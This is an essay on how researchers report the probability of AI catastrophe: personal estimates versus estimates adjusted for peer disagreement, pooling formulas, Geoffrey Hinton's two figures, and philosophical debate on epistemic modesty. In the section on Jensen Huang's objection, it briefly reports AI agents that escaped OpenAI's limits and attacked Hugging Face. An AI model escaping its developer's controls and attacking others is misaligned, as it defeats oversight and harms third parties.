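# Which AI risk estimate an honest researcher should report: a personal one or one adjusted for disagreement

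## The two estimates and how they came to be distinguished

Journalists, officials and colleagues often ask people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called P(doom). There are no past cases from which to calculate it, so every P(doom) figure is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Informed people know that their credences differ widely. A researcher can therefore hold one estimate based on their own reasoning and another that also allows for the different conclusions of people who know just as much.

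Take a researcher whose own reasoning leads to 40%. Her colleagues have read the same papers and seen the same experiments, and they say 10%. She can find no reason to think herself likelier than they are to be right, which in the vocabulary of philosophers makes them her epistemic peers. If she decides to move towards them, she needs a rule for how far. The simplest is a weighted average, or linear pooling. With *p* for her number, *q* for theirs and *w* for the weight she gives her own, the pooled probability *P* is

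$$P = wp + (1-w)q$$

Equal weights give (0.40 + 0.10)/2, or 25%.

The main rival rule averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 40% corresponds to odds of 2/3 and 10% to odds of 1/9. Log-odds pooling sets

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = w\log\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-w)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With equal weights, this means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives odds of about 0.272, or a probability of about 21% (0.272/1.272).

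The four-percentage-point gap between the two formulas would be wider if the colleagues' estimate were very low, because very low estimates reduce the log-odds result much more than the linear one. If the colleagues had said 0.1%, linear pooling would give 20% and log-odds pooling 2.5%. At 0.01%, linear pooling would still give 20%, but log-odds pooling would give less than 1%. Very low estimates of AI risk are common enough for this difference to matter.

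*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for plain averaging on the assumption that one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and the listener cannot tell which expert is which. Under that assumption the plain average is correct. Log-odds pooling can also produce probabilities that total less than 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and each of three experts puts 50% on a different outcome and 25% on each of the other two. Log-odds pooling then gives every outcome 32.5%. Commenters replied with results from the forecasting site Metaculus, where averaging log-odds has beaten averaging probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Neither formula suits experts who hold separate pieces of evidence. If two people start from 50% and each independently finds something that lowers their estimate to 25%, someone who knows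 both findings should go to 10%, below either of them. Choosing a formula therefore requires a judgement about why the colleagues disagree. Choosing the weights requires judgement too. Both calculations above give the colleagues one vote between them; if ten colleagues had one vote each, the plain average would fall to about 13%.

If a journalist asks the researcher what she thinks the chance of catastrophe is, she could truthfully answer 40%, 25% or 21%. If the journalist is calling a dozen researchers to show the spread of opinion, 40% is the useful answer, since her colleagues can give their own estimates. If the journalist wants one expert's advice on how worried readers should be, an adjusted figure is closer to what she would act on herself. Whether that figure is 25% or 21% depends on what she thinks of her colleagues. "What do you think?" could mean either request, and readers who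 see only the number can't tell which one she was answering.

### What each estimate may draw on

The two estimates are usually called the independent impression and the all-things-considered credence (or belief). Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the definitions that most later writers use. An independent impression is what a person would believe if they set aside what other people believe and how trustworthy those people's judgement seems. An all-things-considered belief takes both into account.

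An independent impression can take other people's *reasons* into account. Suppose one of the colleagues explains that developers will see dangerous behaviour in weak systems long before they build strong ones, and will have time to fix it. If the researcher finds this persuasive and lowers her estimate from 40% to 30%, then 30% is her new independent impression, because she has not deferred to anyone. If she finds the argument weak but lowers her estimate anyway, because the colleague is clever and has been right before, she has deferred, and the lower figure belongs only in her all-things-considered credence.

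Knowing only what someone believes can still be informative, because they may have an argument she has not heard. One commenter under Aird's post gave two reasons why people might be unworried about something: they may know a good argument against worrying, or they may never have thought about it much because the worry is unfashionable. Her colleagues' 10% should change her estimate a lot in the first case and very little in the second, but she cannot tell from the number alone which case she is in.

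People often call the independent impression an "inside view", which confuses whose reasoning produced an estimate with what kind of evidence it rests on. In forecasting, taking an inside view means reasoning from the details of the case at hand, while taking an outside view means setting most of those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out. The researcher might reach her 40% by working through how a particular training method could go wrong, or by asking how often a much more capable group has displaced a less capable one, which is an outside view but still entirely her own. Her colleagues may have reached 10% through detailed inside-view modelling, and if she defers to them, her adjusted figure rests partly on that modelling. Aird was wary for this reason when a reader suggested calling the two figures "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs". People add to the confusion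 when they also describe deference to a survey of experts as "taking the outside view".

Betting odds differ from both estimates. Asking which bets a person would accept is a standard way to find out their credence. Someone who would bet on an event at 1:99 and against it at 1:9 presumably thinks its probability is between 1% and 10%. But *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that another person's willingness to take the other side is itself evidence about the event, so a bettor who allows for that has already begun to adjust for disagreement.

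Ordinary betting odds can't measure someone's credence in human extinction. Suppose a researcher bets a dollar on extinction at 99 to 1. If humanity survives, she loses the dollar, and if it doesn't, she can't collect the $99. She should refuse the bet whether her credence is 40% or 90%. She should also be willing to bet against extinction at almost any odds, since nobody will be around to collect if she loses. The odds she accepts therefore don't show what she believes. Alternatively, a sceptic could pay her a dollar now, and she could pay back a larger sum if humanity survives to the deadline. If her credence is 40%, she breaks even by promising about $1.67, provided a dollar is worth the same to her on both dates. It rarely is, so the terms also depend on interest rates and how badly she wants the money early.

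### Where the names came from

The vocabulary came from an argument about conformity. *Conformity Questions*, a 2008 post on the group blog Overcoming Bias, discussed the classic experiments in which a subject hears everyone else in the room give a plainly wrong answer. Over twelve such challenges, a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group, and only 5% went along every time. The post concluded that the subjects had conformed too little, because when eight people contradict your senses, they are usually right.

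Following this advice creates a practical problem, since the opinions of eight people who have all conformed to one another are no longer eight independent pieces of evidence. Rolf Nelson, commenting under the post, complained that there was no accepted term for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others". Hal Finney (2008) took up the complaint in *Naming beliefs* and asked readers for a name. Finney thought these unadjusted beliefs were arguably more helpful to know, "for both majoritarians and others". Majoritarians think one should generally adopt the majority's opinion, so they need to know what people believe before they adjust for one another's views.

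Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested the name "independent impression". According to *Independent impression*, the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on the term, several readers supported it, but the choice of name remained unsettled. Yudkowsky had also suggested "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression", and the economist Robin Hanson had suggested "first impression" and "independent belief".

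A year later Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, asked which habits would help a community spread accurate beliefs and contain inaccurate ones. They first considered honesty, but found it too vague for this purpose. People can be sincere about carelessly formed opinions, and Salamon and Rayhawk saw little reason to expect that kind of sincerity to favour true ideas over false ones. They put more value on being honest about one's evidence and about what actually caused one's beliefs. They also considered a rule of passing on only what one has checked for oneself, but judged it far too burdensome. They saw Nelson's distinction as a way to keep learning from other people without counting the same evidence more than once.

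Salamon and Rayhawk's version was stricter than the one Aird later wrote down. An "individual impression" could rest only on evidence the person had verified, and everything learned from other people's impressions went into "beliefs". In a comment on the post, Hanson (2009) liked the proposal and asked whether someone who has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia, or someone who dimly remembers looking it up years ago, would be reporting an impression.

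Because a fact from an encyclopedia is a reason anyone may use, Aird's wording removes some of the difficulty, but not all of it. Suppose the researcher has no view of her own on how soon very capable AI will arrive, takes a date from a survey of experts, and reasons from there to 40%. She has relied entirely on the experts for the date, though she has deferred to nobody about catastrophe. Most people would call her 40% an independent impression, yet it would change if the experts changed their date. Nearly every estimate of AI risk contains borrowed premises like this, so an impression can be more or less independent, and a researcher who reports one would do well to mention what she has borrowed.

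The distinction then went largely unused until about 2017, when Katja Grace, who later led large surveys of AI researchers, applied it in several posts. Around the same time, Gregory Lewis independently coined equivalent terms, "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

Aird's 2021 post set out norms for using the two terms. Aird tries to track the two beliefs separately, to feel comfortable reporting his independent impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two he is reporting. He bases decisions on his all-things-considered belief. For example, his independent impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might well be more likely than extinction and deserved more attention than it was getting. Few people who had thought hard about such risks agreed, so he let the prevailing view among them guide his choice of research and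 career, but he still thought his impression was worth stating from time to time. He feared that if nobody stated their independent impressions, the community would end up with "overly certain and homogenous beliefs".

One reader objected that people should also act on their independent impressions, because they understand those better and because the community's work would then be spread across many views rather than concentrated on the most popular one. Aird answered that people differ in what they are good at, so someone suited to a project they find second-best may do more good there. Another objection was that people may not be able to keep two sets of beliefs separate for long, since each is likely to influence the other. A commenter who shared this doubt suggested that people whose main contribution is their opinions should to some extent ignore what others believe, and accept that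 their own beliefs will then be a worse guide to action. That advice suits a researcher whom journalists call for an estimate, but she also has her own decisions to make, and following it would give her worse beliefs to base them on.

### What a P(doom) figure is a probability of

None of this helps if two people are estimating different things, as they often are with P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally covers extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. The exact list varies between speakers, and there is no standard method for estimating the probability. Much of the literature on existential risk focuses on humanity's future potential. By that standard, a terrible disaster from which people could recover may not count as doom, though a newspaper reader would surely call it that.

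A survey question about AI risk can be worded in several ways. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave participants one of three versions. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome arising from human *inability to control* advanced AI, which excludes a war fought with AI weapons that people fully control. The third added a limit of 100 years. Even a single version can produce two different headline figures, because the mean and median can differ. The first version had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

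The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted form of that question, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely reasons for the gap: the audience had chosen to attend and was a different population from the AI researchers, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, people picked ranges instead of giving free answers, and AI had advanced in the more than two years between the surveys.

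Assumptions about the world matter as much to a risk estimate as the outcome and the deadline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an extinction probability is informative when its time horizon, evidence, definition of the endpoint and assumptions about how people deploy AI are all clear. Even on the same day, the same person should give a higher probability when assuming that nobody will slow development than when allowing for government intervention.

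So the researcher and her colleagues may not disagree at all. Suppose her 40% covers extinction or permanent loss of control at any time in the future, and their 10% covers only extinction before 2100. The colleagues might also put 20% on a permanent loss of control before 2100 that leaves people alive, and another 10% on either outcome happening later, which would bring their total to 40% too. If she averages her 40% with their 10% and tells the journalist 25%, she is correcting for a disagreement that does not exist, and the 25% is not the probability of either event.

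## Geoffrey Hinton's "more than 50%" and "10 to 20%"

Geoffrey Hinton once gave both kinds of estimate in a single answer. Hinton, a computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work that led to modern neural networks. He left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, held a question-and-answer session with him and published the recording on YouTube on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, Hinton said of existential risk, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%", "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said 10 to 20% was a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know", and added that humanity had a good chance of surviving.

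This is close to the distinction between an independent impression and an all-things-considered credence, though Hinton used neither term. His phrase "I don't say that" is awkward because people usually talk this way about an opinion they are keeping to themselves.

### His public figures from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, fifteen months before METR published the recording, Hinton declined to give a number when Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed, said it was somewhere between naught and 100 percent, and settled on "not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." News articles repeated the phrase without the exchange around it, so a forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, supplied a transcript. The post concluded that his credence could be above or below 1%, or even 10%, and that he might have preferred not to give a number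 on the record.

Hinton's first public estimate was 10%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), dates it to 2023, and ZME Science reports that it covered a 30-year period. Both present it as his own and mention neither a higher estimate nor any adjustment for other people's views.

In December 2024, a presenter on the BBC's *Today* programme asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance. Hinton said not really, and gave 10 to 20%. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor also on the programme, told him he was going up, and Hinton agreed that any change was upwards. The Guardian reported this as news in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), describing the range as the chance of extinction within three decades. But Hinton had already given METR the same range in June, along with a figure of more than 50%.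 In the reported exchange, he didn't mention the higher figure or the other people whose opinions had produced the range.

In April 2025, Hinton gave an estimate for a different outcome. Nolan (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, quoted him telling CBS that he was in the "unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over". A takeover need not kill everyone, so this range covers more than the one he gave on *Today*. He called it "just a wild guess", in TechSpot's transcription of the interview. He mentioned other experts only to say that nearly all of them would put the probability between 1% and 99%. LeCun, who has called the threat "preposterously ridiculous", is presumably an exception. Hinton's agreement with Musk doesn't show that he moved towards Musk's estimate, and nothing in the quoted remarks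 suggests that his own reasoning had led him to a higher number. In another 2025 interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that "we don't know how much of a risk it is".

On 9 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He replied that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes this reply but summarises it as "over a 10% probability", which slightly overstates it. Hinton was judging a figure someone else had proposed, and in the reports he again mentions neither the 50% nor an adjustment for disagreement.

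According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he also told *Newsnight* that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, and that he now thought a catastrophe might happen within perhaps ten years or less. He had earlier thought of 30 to 50 years, and then of 10 to 20. His percentage had hardly moved since 2023, but the same percentage over a shorter period is a stronger claim. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over 30 years, the risk in the first decade is about 3.5%, so a 10% risk within one decade is nearly three times as high.

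In the Guardian interview of 13 October 2026, Hinton returned to 10 to 20%, this time over the coming decades. He said what the number was for, but accounts of the interview do not report him explaining that it was an average of opinions.

A week later he was at a science festival in Tenerife, and El País ran Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026) under a headline that quotes him as seeing "a 1% chance it will destroy us". He had called that figure silly on *Newsnight* six weeks earlier. He may have changed his mind, but a one-line quotation is weak evidence of so large a change. He may instead have been thinking of a nearer deadline, or the quotation may have left out a word or two, since "more than 1%" was the lower limit he gave on CBS in 2025.

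The METR session is the only one of these occasions on which Hinton is on record giving both numbers and the reason for the gap. People who cite him mostly give only one number. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, reports that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" is above 50 percent. The label is accurate, but the page is about what to make of disagreement between experts, and it doesn't mention that Hinton came down to 10 to 20% because of that disagreement. *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, a list of sources for a campaigning video, quotes the remark about 50% but leaves out the words that follow, "but I don't say that". The newspapers print the 10 to 20%, so two people could each have an accurate quotation from Hinton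 and disagree by a factor of three about what he thinks.

### Did he defer, or did he withhold?

The METR answer has two possible readings. Hinton may have deferred to others and believed 10 to 20%, while more than 50% was only his independent impression. Or he may have withheld his actual belief of more than 50% and given the public a lower number.

Hinton's description of the 10 to 20% range suggests that he is deferring to others. He says it takes into account the opinions of everyone he knows, which is almost the definition of an all-things-considered credence. His closing remark also fits this reading, since "a good chance of surviving" naturally describes a chance of 80 or 90% and would be rather generous for anything under 50%.

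Hinton had also argued for deference in public. In a November 2023 dispute covered in Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, he complained that LeCun's tiny estimate of the risk meant that LeCun "puts a big weight on his own opinion" and hardly any on those of "many other equally qualified experts". LeCun replied that he just thought those experts' assumptions were wrong. Someone who makes Hinton's complaint but keeps his own estimate of 50% when equally qualified people say 5% is doing what Hinton accused LeCun of doing.

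The case for withholding rests on the first half of the answer. Hinton said "I actually think", in the present tense, and contrasted what he thinks with what he says. Someone who had really moved to 15% would no longer think the risk was above 50%, and could have said instead that his own reasoning alone suggested a risk that high. "Plausible" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either likely to be right or likely to sound right to other people.

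Even so, the reason he gave for his silence was that other people think the risk is lower. He didn't say that a higher number would hurt his credibility or influence, which would have to be his motive if he were softening the figure strategically. He may have meant that, but he went straight on to explain how the lower figure takes other people's opinions into account, which he didn't need to do if he was only protecting his image.

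Deference therefore explains more of what he said. The strongest evidence against it is his use of the word "think", but that is weak evidence in a spoken answer because the word fits either estimate. An interviewer could settle the matter by asking Hinton which figure he would use for a personal decision that nobody else would hear about.

On either account, though, "I don't say that" was true. He had two numbers, and for the most part the public heard one.

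### How much weight he gave himself

Hinton named no weights and didn't say who "everybody I know" was, so any calculation can only be an illustration. Suppose that his own estimate is exactly 50%, that the others average 5%, which was the median answer in the large survey of AI researchers, and that he publishes the middle of his range, 15%. Rearranging the formula for linear pooling gives the weight on his own view:

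$$w = \frac{P-q}{p-q} = \frac{0.15-0.05}{0.50-0.05} \approx 0.22$$

The weight on his own view would be 11% at the low end of his range (10%) and 33% at the high end (20%). Under log-odds pooling, he would need a weight of about 41% on his own view to reach 15%. He said "more than 50%", so his starting point may have been higher. If it was 70%, linear pooling implies a weight of only about 15%.

Whether giving his own estimate 22% of the weight is modest depends on how many people he was averaging with. With one equally reliable colleague it would be very modest, since an equal split would give him half the weight. But if everyone has an equal vote, 22% is about one person's share in a group of four or five, and Hinton surely knows more AI researchers than that. Suppose there were 49 others, averaging 5%. Equal votes would have given him an estimate of 5.9%. To get to 15%, he would have had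 to count himself about fourteen times as heavily as each of them, which is hard to reconcile with what he said to LeCun.

But the people he knows may be more worried than the typical survey respondent. If the 49 averaged a little over 14%, counting all 50 people equally would give 15%. That is plausible because the mean answer in the same survey was 16.2%, three times the median, and Hinton's acquaintances include Bengio, who shares his alarm. If the others average 16.2%, he can't reach 15% by giving his own estimate any positive weight, because both his estimate and their average are above 15%.

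The published range is therefore compatible with Hinton counting his own view as one among fifty or trusting it far more than anyone else's. A listener who hears only "10 to 20%" can't work back to the 50% or tell whether people disagreed, which she might well want to know. A group in which everybody independently says 15% produces the same figure as one in which a very well-informed person says 50% and most of the others say 5%.

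### The objection that the number has no science behind it

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the 10 to 20% figure in September 2026 on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," he said of Hinton (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said the figure was "not grounded on science". He added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," and said that being an alarmist does not mean that one is doing a social good (Shaw 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity*). He also called such predictions "hurtful" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*).

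Huang prefers to discuss the danger as a series of engineering problems. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the podcast, reports his argument that companies can deal with loss of control through isolation and testing, and his statement that Nvidia spends 80% of its effort on verification. He also holds that a laboratory should not release an AI it can't control, a position reflected in the title of Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026). A company could follow that rule without estimating the probability of extinction, but it would still need a way to judge whether it could control its AI.

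The complaint about Hinton's record is partly right. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and Huang's criticism covered that forecast too, according to 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. Hinton has admitted the mistake. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, which summarizes a 2025 talk, reports him saying that he was out by about a factor of three on the timing. Such a bad miss is a reason for both Hinton and others to give his impression less weight. But the complaint goes too far in covering "all of his predictions". Hinton told the Guardian that a few years ago people dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The newspaper set his remark beside an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits.

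Hinton almost completely concedes that the figure is unscientific, and he had already called it a wild guess. According to 凤凰网, which describes Huang as putting the probability at zero, Hinton answered him that nobody can assess this risk scientifically because nothing like it has happened before, so everyone is going by gut feeling. That applies to zero as much as to 15%, so Huang's objection is a good reason to distrust anyone's precise figure but doesn't support a low one.

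Hinton added that people's gut feelings tend to agree with their financial interests. He was clearly referring to Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies run on. The remark also raises a problem for Hinton's own 10 to 20%, a range he reached by moving towards people who see less risk. If some of them see less risk because they have money in the industry, their opinions are worse evidence than he had assumed, and he should move back towards 50%. He has not changed his published range. Huang could answer that a scientist who has become famous for his warnings has a stake too, and by that argument Hinton would have to lower his estimate instead.

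### Whether a warning has to be sincere

In the Guardian interview, Hinton also replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific. If someone tells you there is a 10% possibility that a bus will crash, he said, you don't get on the bus. In 凤凰网's fuller version, he says that this is the purpose of giving a number at all, and that nobody knows how serious the danger is, only that it is serious.

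One might conclude from this that Hinton's 10 to 20% is a warning, like a fire alarm, and that it is a mistake to ask whether he believes it. The bus argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, since nobody would board at either 10% or 50%. Any probability above some low threshold leads to the same decision, so a speaker who is sure only that the risk exceeds that threshold can choose a round number in good conscience.

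Other choices depend on the figure. A passenger who needs to reach a hospital might accept a 10% risk of a crash but refuse a 50% one. AI is more like the hospital trip than an ordinary bus ride, because people expect to gain a great deal from it. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton himself talks about new medical treatments. A government could reasonably slow AI development if the risk were 15% and stop it if the risk were 50%.

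Listeners also take the number as evidence. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post about how far to trust Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, describes a friend who was unconvinced by the usual arguments about AI risk but was persuaded after hearing Hinton. The friend was relying on what Hinton believed, so if Hinton had chosen his words only for their effect, they would have given the friend no evidence.

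Hinton can also warn people without a percentage, and often has. His phrase "not inconceivable" contained none. At another event, reported in the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, he said the threat "is a real risk that we need to think about". After he briefed US senators in September 2026, he told the Atlantic that the argument that had got through to them was a comparison with how the Food and Drug Administration checks that medicines are safe. Adding "10 to 20%" to a warning gives the impression that the speaker has weighed the matter and come to a figure, so it seems fair to ask that the figure be one he believes.

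A warning can still be much rougher than a forecast, and Hinton told the CBS audience how rough his was by calling it "just a wild guess." If he had deferred to others' views, the range was his sincere credence, and he could also use it as a warning. If he was withholding a personal estimate above 50%, the lower end was still honest, because anyone who thinks the risk is above 50% also thinks it is above 10%. But the upper end was misleading, since it implied that he thought the risk was no more than 20%. "At least 10%" would have been true in either case and just as effective as a warning.

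## Gregory Lewis's oak tree example: should disagreement change a researcher's own credence

If Hinton was deferring to the people he knows, he lowered his estimate from more than 50% to 10 to 20% because of their opinions. That makes sense only if other people's opinions are a good reason to change one's mind. If they are not, the researcher whose own reasoning leads to 40% should still believe 40% after hearing her colleagues' opinions, and she would have no reason to believe the 25% she might give a journalist.

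Gregory Lewis, who was then studying catastrophic biological risks, argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (October 2017) that people should in virtually all cases give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other epistemic peer. He thinks people should usually publish their own estimate, unadjusted for disagreement, but his main example is about what they should believe.

### Adam, Beatrice and Oliver

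Adam and Beatrice are trying to decide whether a tree is an oak. They are perfect peers, and they have argued long enough that each knows every consideration the other relies on. Adam still has a credence of 0.8 that it is an oak, and Beatrice 0.4. Oliver knows only these two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he settles on 0.6.

Lewis says that splitting the difference gives Oliver the lowest expected error, and that over ten thousand such trees Oliver would do better this way than by leaning towards either friend. The claim is easy to check with the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts that squares the difference between the credence and the truth (1 if the tree is an oak, 0 if it isn't).

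| | Adam (0.8) | Beatrice (0.4) | Average of their penalties | Oliver (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tree is an oak | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The tree is not an oak | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In both cases, Oliver's penalty is 0.04 lower than the average of the other two penalties. One of the other two always does better than him on any given tree, but he can't tell in advance which one.

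Oliver's advantage depends on squaring the distance between a credence and the truth. If the penalty were the plain distance, his would only equal the average of his friends' penalties. But plain distance is a strange way to score a credence. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Under this rule, someone whose credence in heads is 0.6 would expect a lower penalty from claiming to be certain of heads (0.40) than from reporting 0.6 (0.48).

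Adam knows everything Oliver knows and has also looked at the leaves, but Lewis argues that this doesn't entitle him to stay closer to 0.8. Adam's 0.8 already reflects what he saw, so if he moves to 0.6 and then goes back up a little because the leaves look convincing, he has counted them twice. Beatrice saw the same leaves and wasn't persuaded. Either she or Adam could be missing something, and since they are peers, the two explanations are equally likely. The right credence given the evidence shouldn't depend on which of them is judging it.

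Lewis adds that Oliver could make money from their disagreement. He could sell Adam a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if the tree is an oak, and buy the same ticket from Beatrice for 40 cents. He would keep 40 cents whether or not the tree was an oak, even though Adam and Beatrice would each think their price was fair.

Log-odds pooling would give Oliver about 0.62 rather than the plain average, and Lewis admits in a footnote that averaging doesn't quite work as a rule for peers. He borrows a counterexample from Hal Finney. Two coins are tossed out of sight, and two people each learn how a different coin landed. Each hears "heads" and puts the chance of two heads at 1/2. When they compare numbers, both should become certain, because anyone who had heard "tails" would have said zero. Averaging would leave them at 1/2. The problem doesn't arise for the oak tree because Adam and Beatrice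 have already shared everything. AI researchers are somewhere in between, since they read many of the same papers but each also knows things the others don't.

### From two people to a hundred

Lewis compares people to cheap thermometers. A single reading may be well off, but the average of many is usually close. The same happens when people guess how many sweets are in a jar. If the guesses scatter around the true number, the average's typical error is that of a single guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

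The square-root rule works only if people make their mistakes independently. If *σ* is one person's typical error, *n* the number of people and *ρ* the correlation between any two people's errors, then

$$\text{typical error of the average} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of even an infinitely large crowd would have an error about 71% as large as one person's. Lewis accepts that people's opinions may not be independent, and for this reason he discounts the popularity of religious belief as evidence that God exists. Estimates of AI risk are surely correlated too, because people take them from the same few arguments and from one another. A hundred AI researchers' estimates are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent estimates would be. But they may still count as several independent estimates, while the researcher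 who puts the risk at 40% has only one.

Lewis thinks a person should move more than halfway toward the views of people who know more. For example, someone with a sundial who can see an atomic clock should go by the atomic clock. His practical rule is to find the experts on a question, believe what they believe if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

### Elga's horse races

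Philosophers had been arguing about cases like this for a decade. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of disagreement*, and Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defended versions of the equal weight view, Elga's term for the idea that a person should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own.

Elga argues for giving a peer's judgment the same weight as your own by imagining that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You start out thinking that she is as good at this as you are. Suppose that whenever you disagree, you may be 70% confident that you were right. After many disagreements, you would be almost certain that your record was better than hers, and so that you were the better judge. But you haven't checked any of the results. You have only compared your answers with hers and assumed that she was wrong most of the time. Elga thinks this conclusion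 would be absurd even if you really were the better judge, because comparing answers gives you no evidence of it.

In Elga's final version of the view, your confidence that you are right should equal what it would have been before you thought the question through, given what you later learn about the circumstances of the disagreement. He uses Christensen's example of dividing a restaurant bill. You calculate your share as $28 and your friend calculates it as $280, which is obviously too much for a modest dinner. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if your friend's answer struck you as insane, your friend had probably made the mistake, so you may stick with $28 rather than meet in the middle. But if your friend finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been right in about half of past disputes like this, you should think you are both equally likely to be right.

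Some people find a 90% chance of AI catastrophe ridiculous, and others find 0.1% ridiculous. Because both sides react this way, the reaction gives neither much reason to trust its own estimate.

### Kelly's reply that the evidence still counts

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly agrees that someone in Oliver's position, who knows only that one peer says 0.8 and another says 0.2, can reasonably settle on 0.5. He denies that the peers themselves are in this position, because they still have the evidence.

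Suppose the evidence supports 0.2. You said 0.2 because you read it correctly, and I said 0.8 because I misread it. On the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5. Kelly thinks that I should obviously come down and that you should plausibly go up a little, but he finds it hard to believe that we should move equally far. After we meet, our evidence is everything we had before plus the facts that you arrived at 0.2 and I arrived at 0.8. On the equal weight view, those two facts alone determine our new credence, and the original evidence has no further role.

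He then considers two peers who are both wrong. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one of them holds 0.7 and the other 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. If splitting the difference were enough to make a belief reasonable, 0.8 would now be reasonable, even though neither peer had good grounds for confidence or gave the other any. Two AI researchers with the same blind spot could reassure each other in this way, whether their estimates are both too high or too low.

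Kelly is right that averaging can't turn bad reasoning into good reasoning. But his account is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether she is the one who misread the evidence, since a person with a credence of 0.8 thinks the evidence supports 0.8. Elga's race judges have the same problem. Kelly's argument does give her a reason to recheck the evidence when she learns that peers disagree, and to let what she finds affect how much she changes her credence.

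Kelly also doubts that evidence always supports one exact number. If your credence is 0.7, mine is slightly lower, and we each recognise the other's as perfectly reasonable, he sees no reason for either of us to change. His view seems to fit AI risk well when estimates are close, because nobody thinks the evidence supports 12% over 13%. It is much harder to apply to estimates of 10% and 40%. A researcher who called both perfectly reasonable would be admitting that she had no particular reason to believe 40%.

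So even the main critic of equal weighting thinks that people who have read the evidence correctly should sometimes move towards those who haven't. He also finds it plausible that most of us are too confident in our controversial opinions. The researcher can reject Lewis's strong modesty and still conclude that she should lower her 40% somewhat if her colleagues are her peers.

### Whether modesty undermines itself

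As Weatherson points out, the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, and many good philosophers reject it, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give up modesty. Christensen cites a survey analysis that found two randomly chosen philosophers are likely to disagree on roughly half of 100 questions, so anyone who is modest about philosophy has to be modest about nearly all of it.

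Lewis recommends modesty on every question except modesty itself. He concedes that few of the experts he would consult share his view, and he offers what he calls incomplete defences. The philosophers who disagree may mean only that people are entitled to keep their own view, and modesty could still be more accurate. Other theories also have trouble when applied to themselves. For example, a theory of how to act when unsure which moral theory is true has difficulty with doubts about that very theory. The views that avoid the problem tend to be less plausible. If you think bin collection is on Thursday and all your neighbours put their bins out on Tuesday, a view on which you needn't reconsider is consistent, but following it will make you miss the collection.

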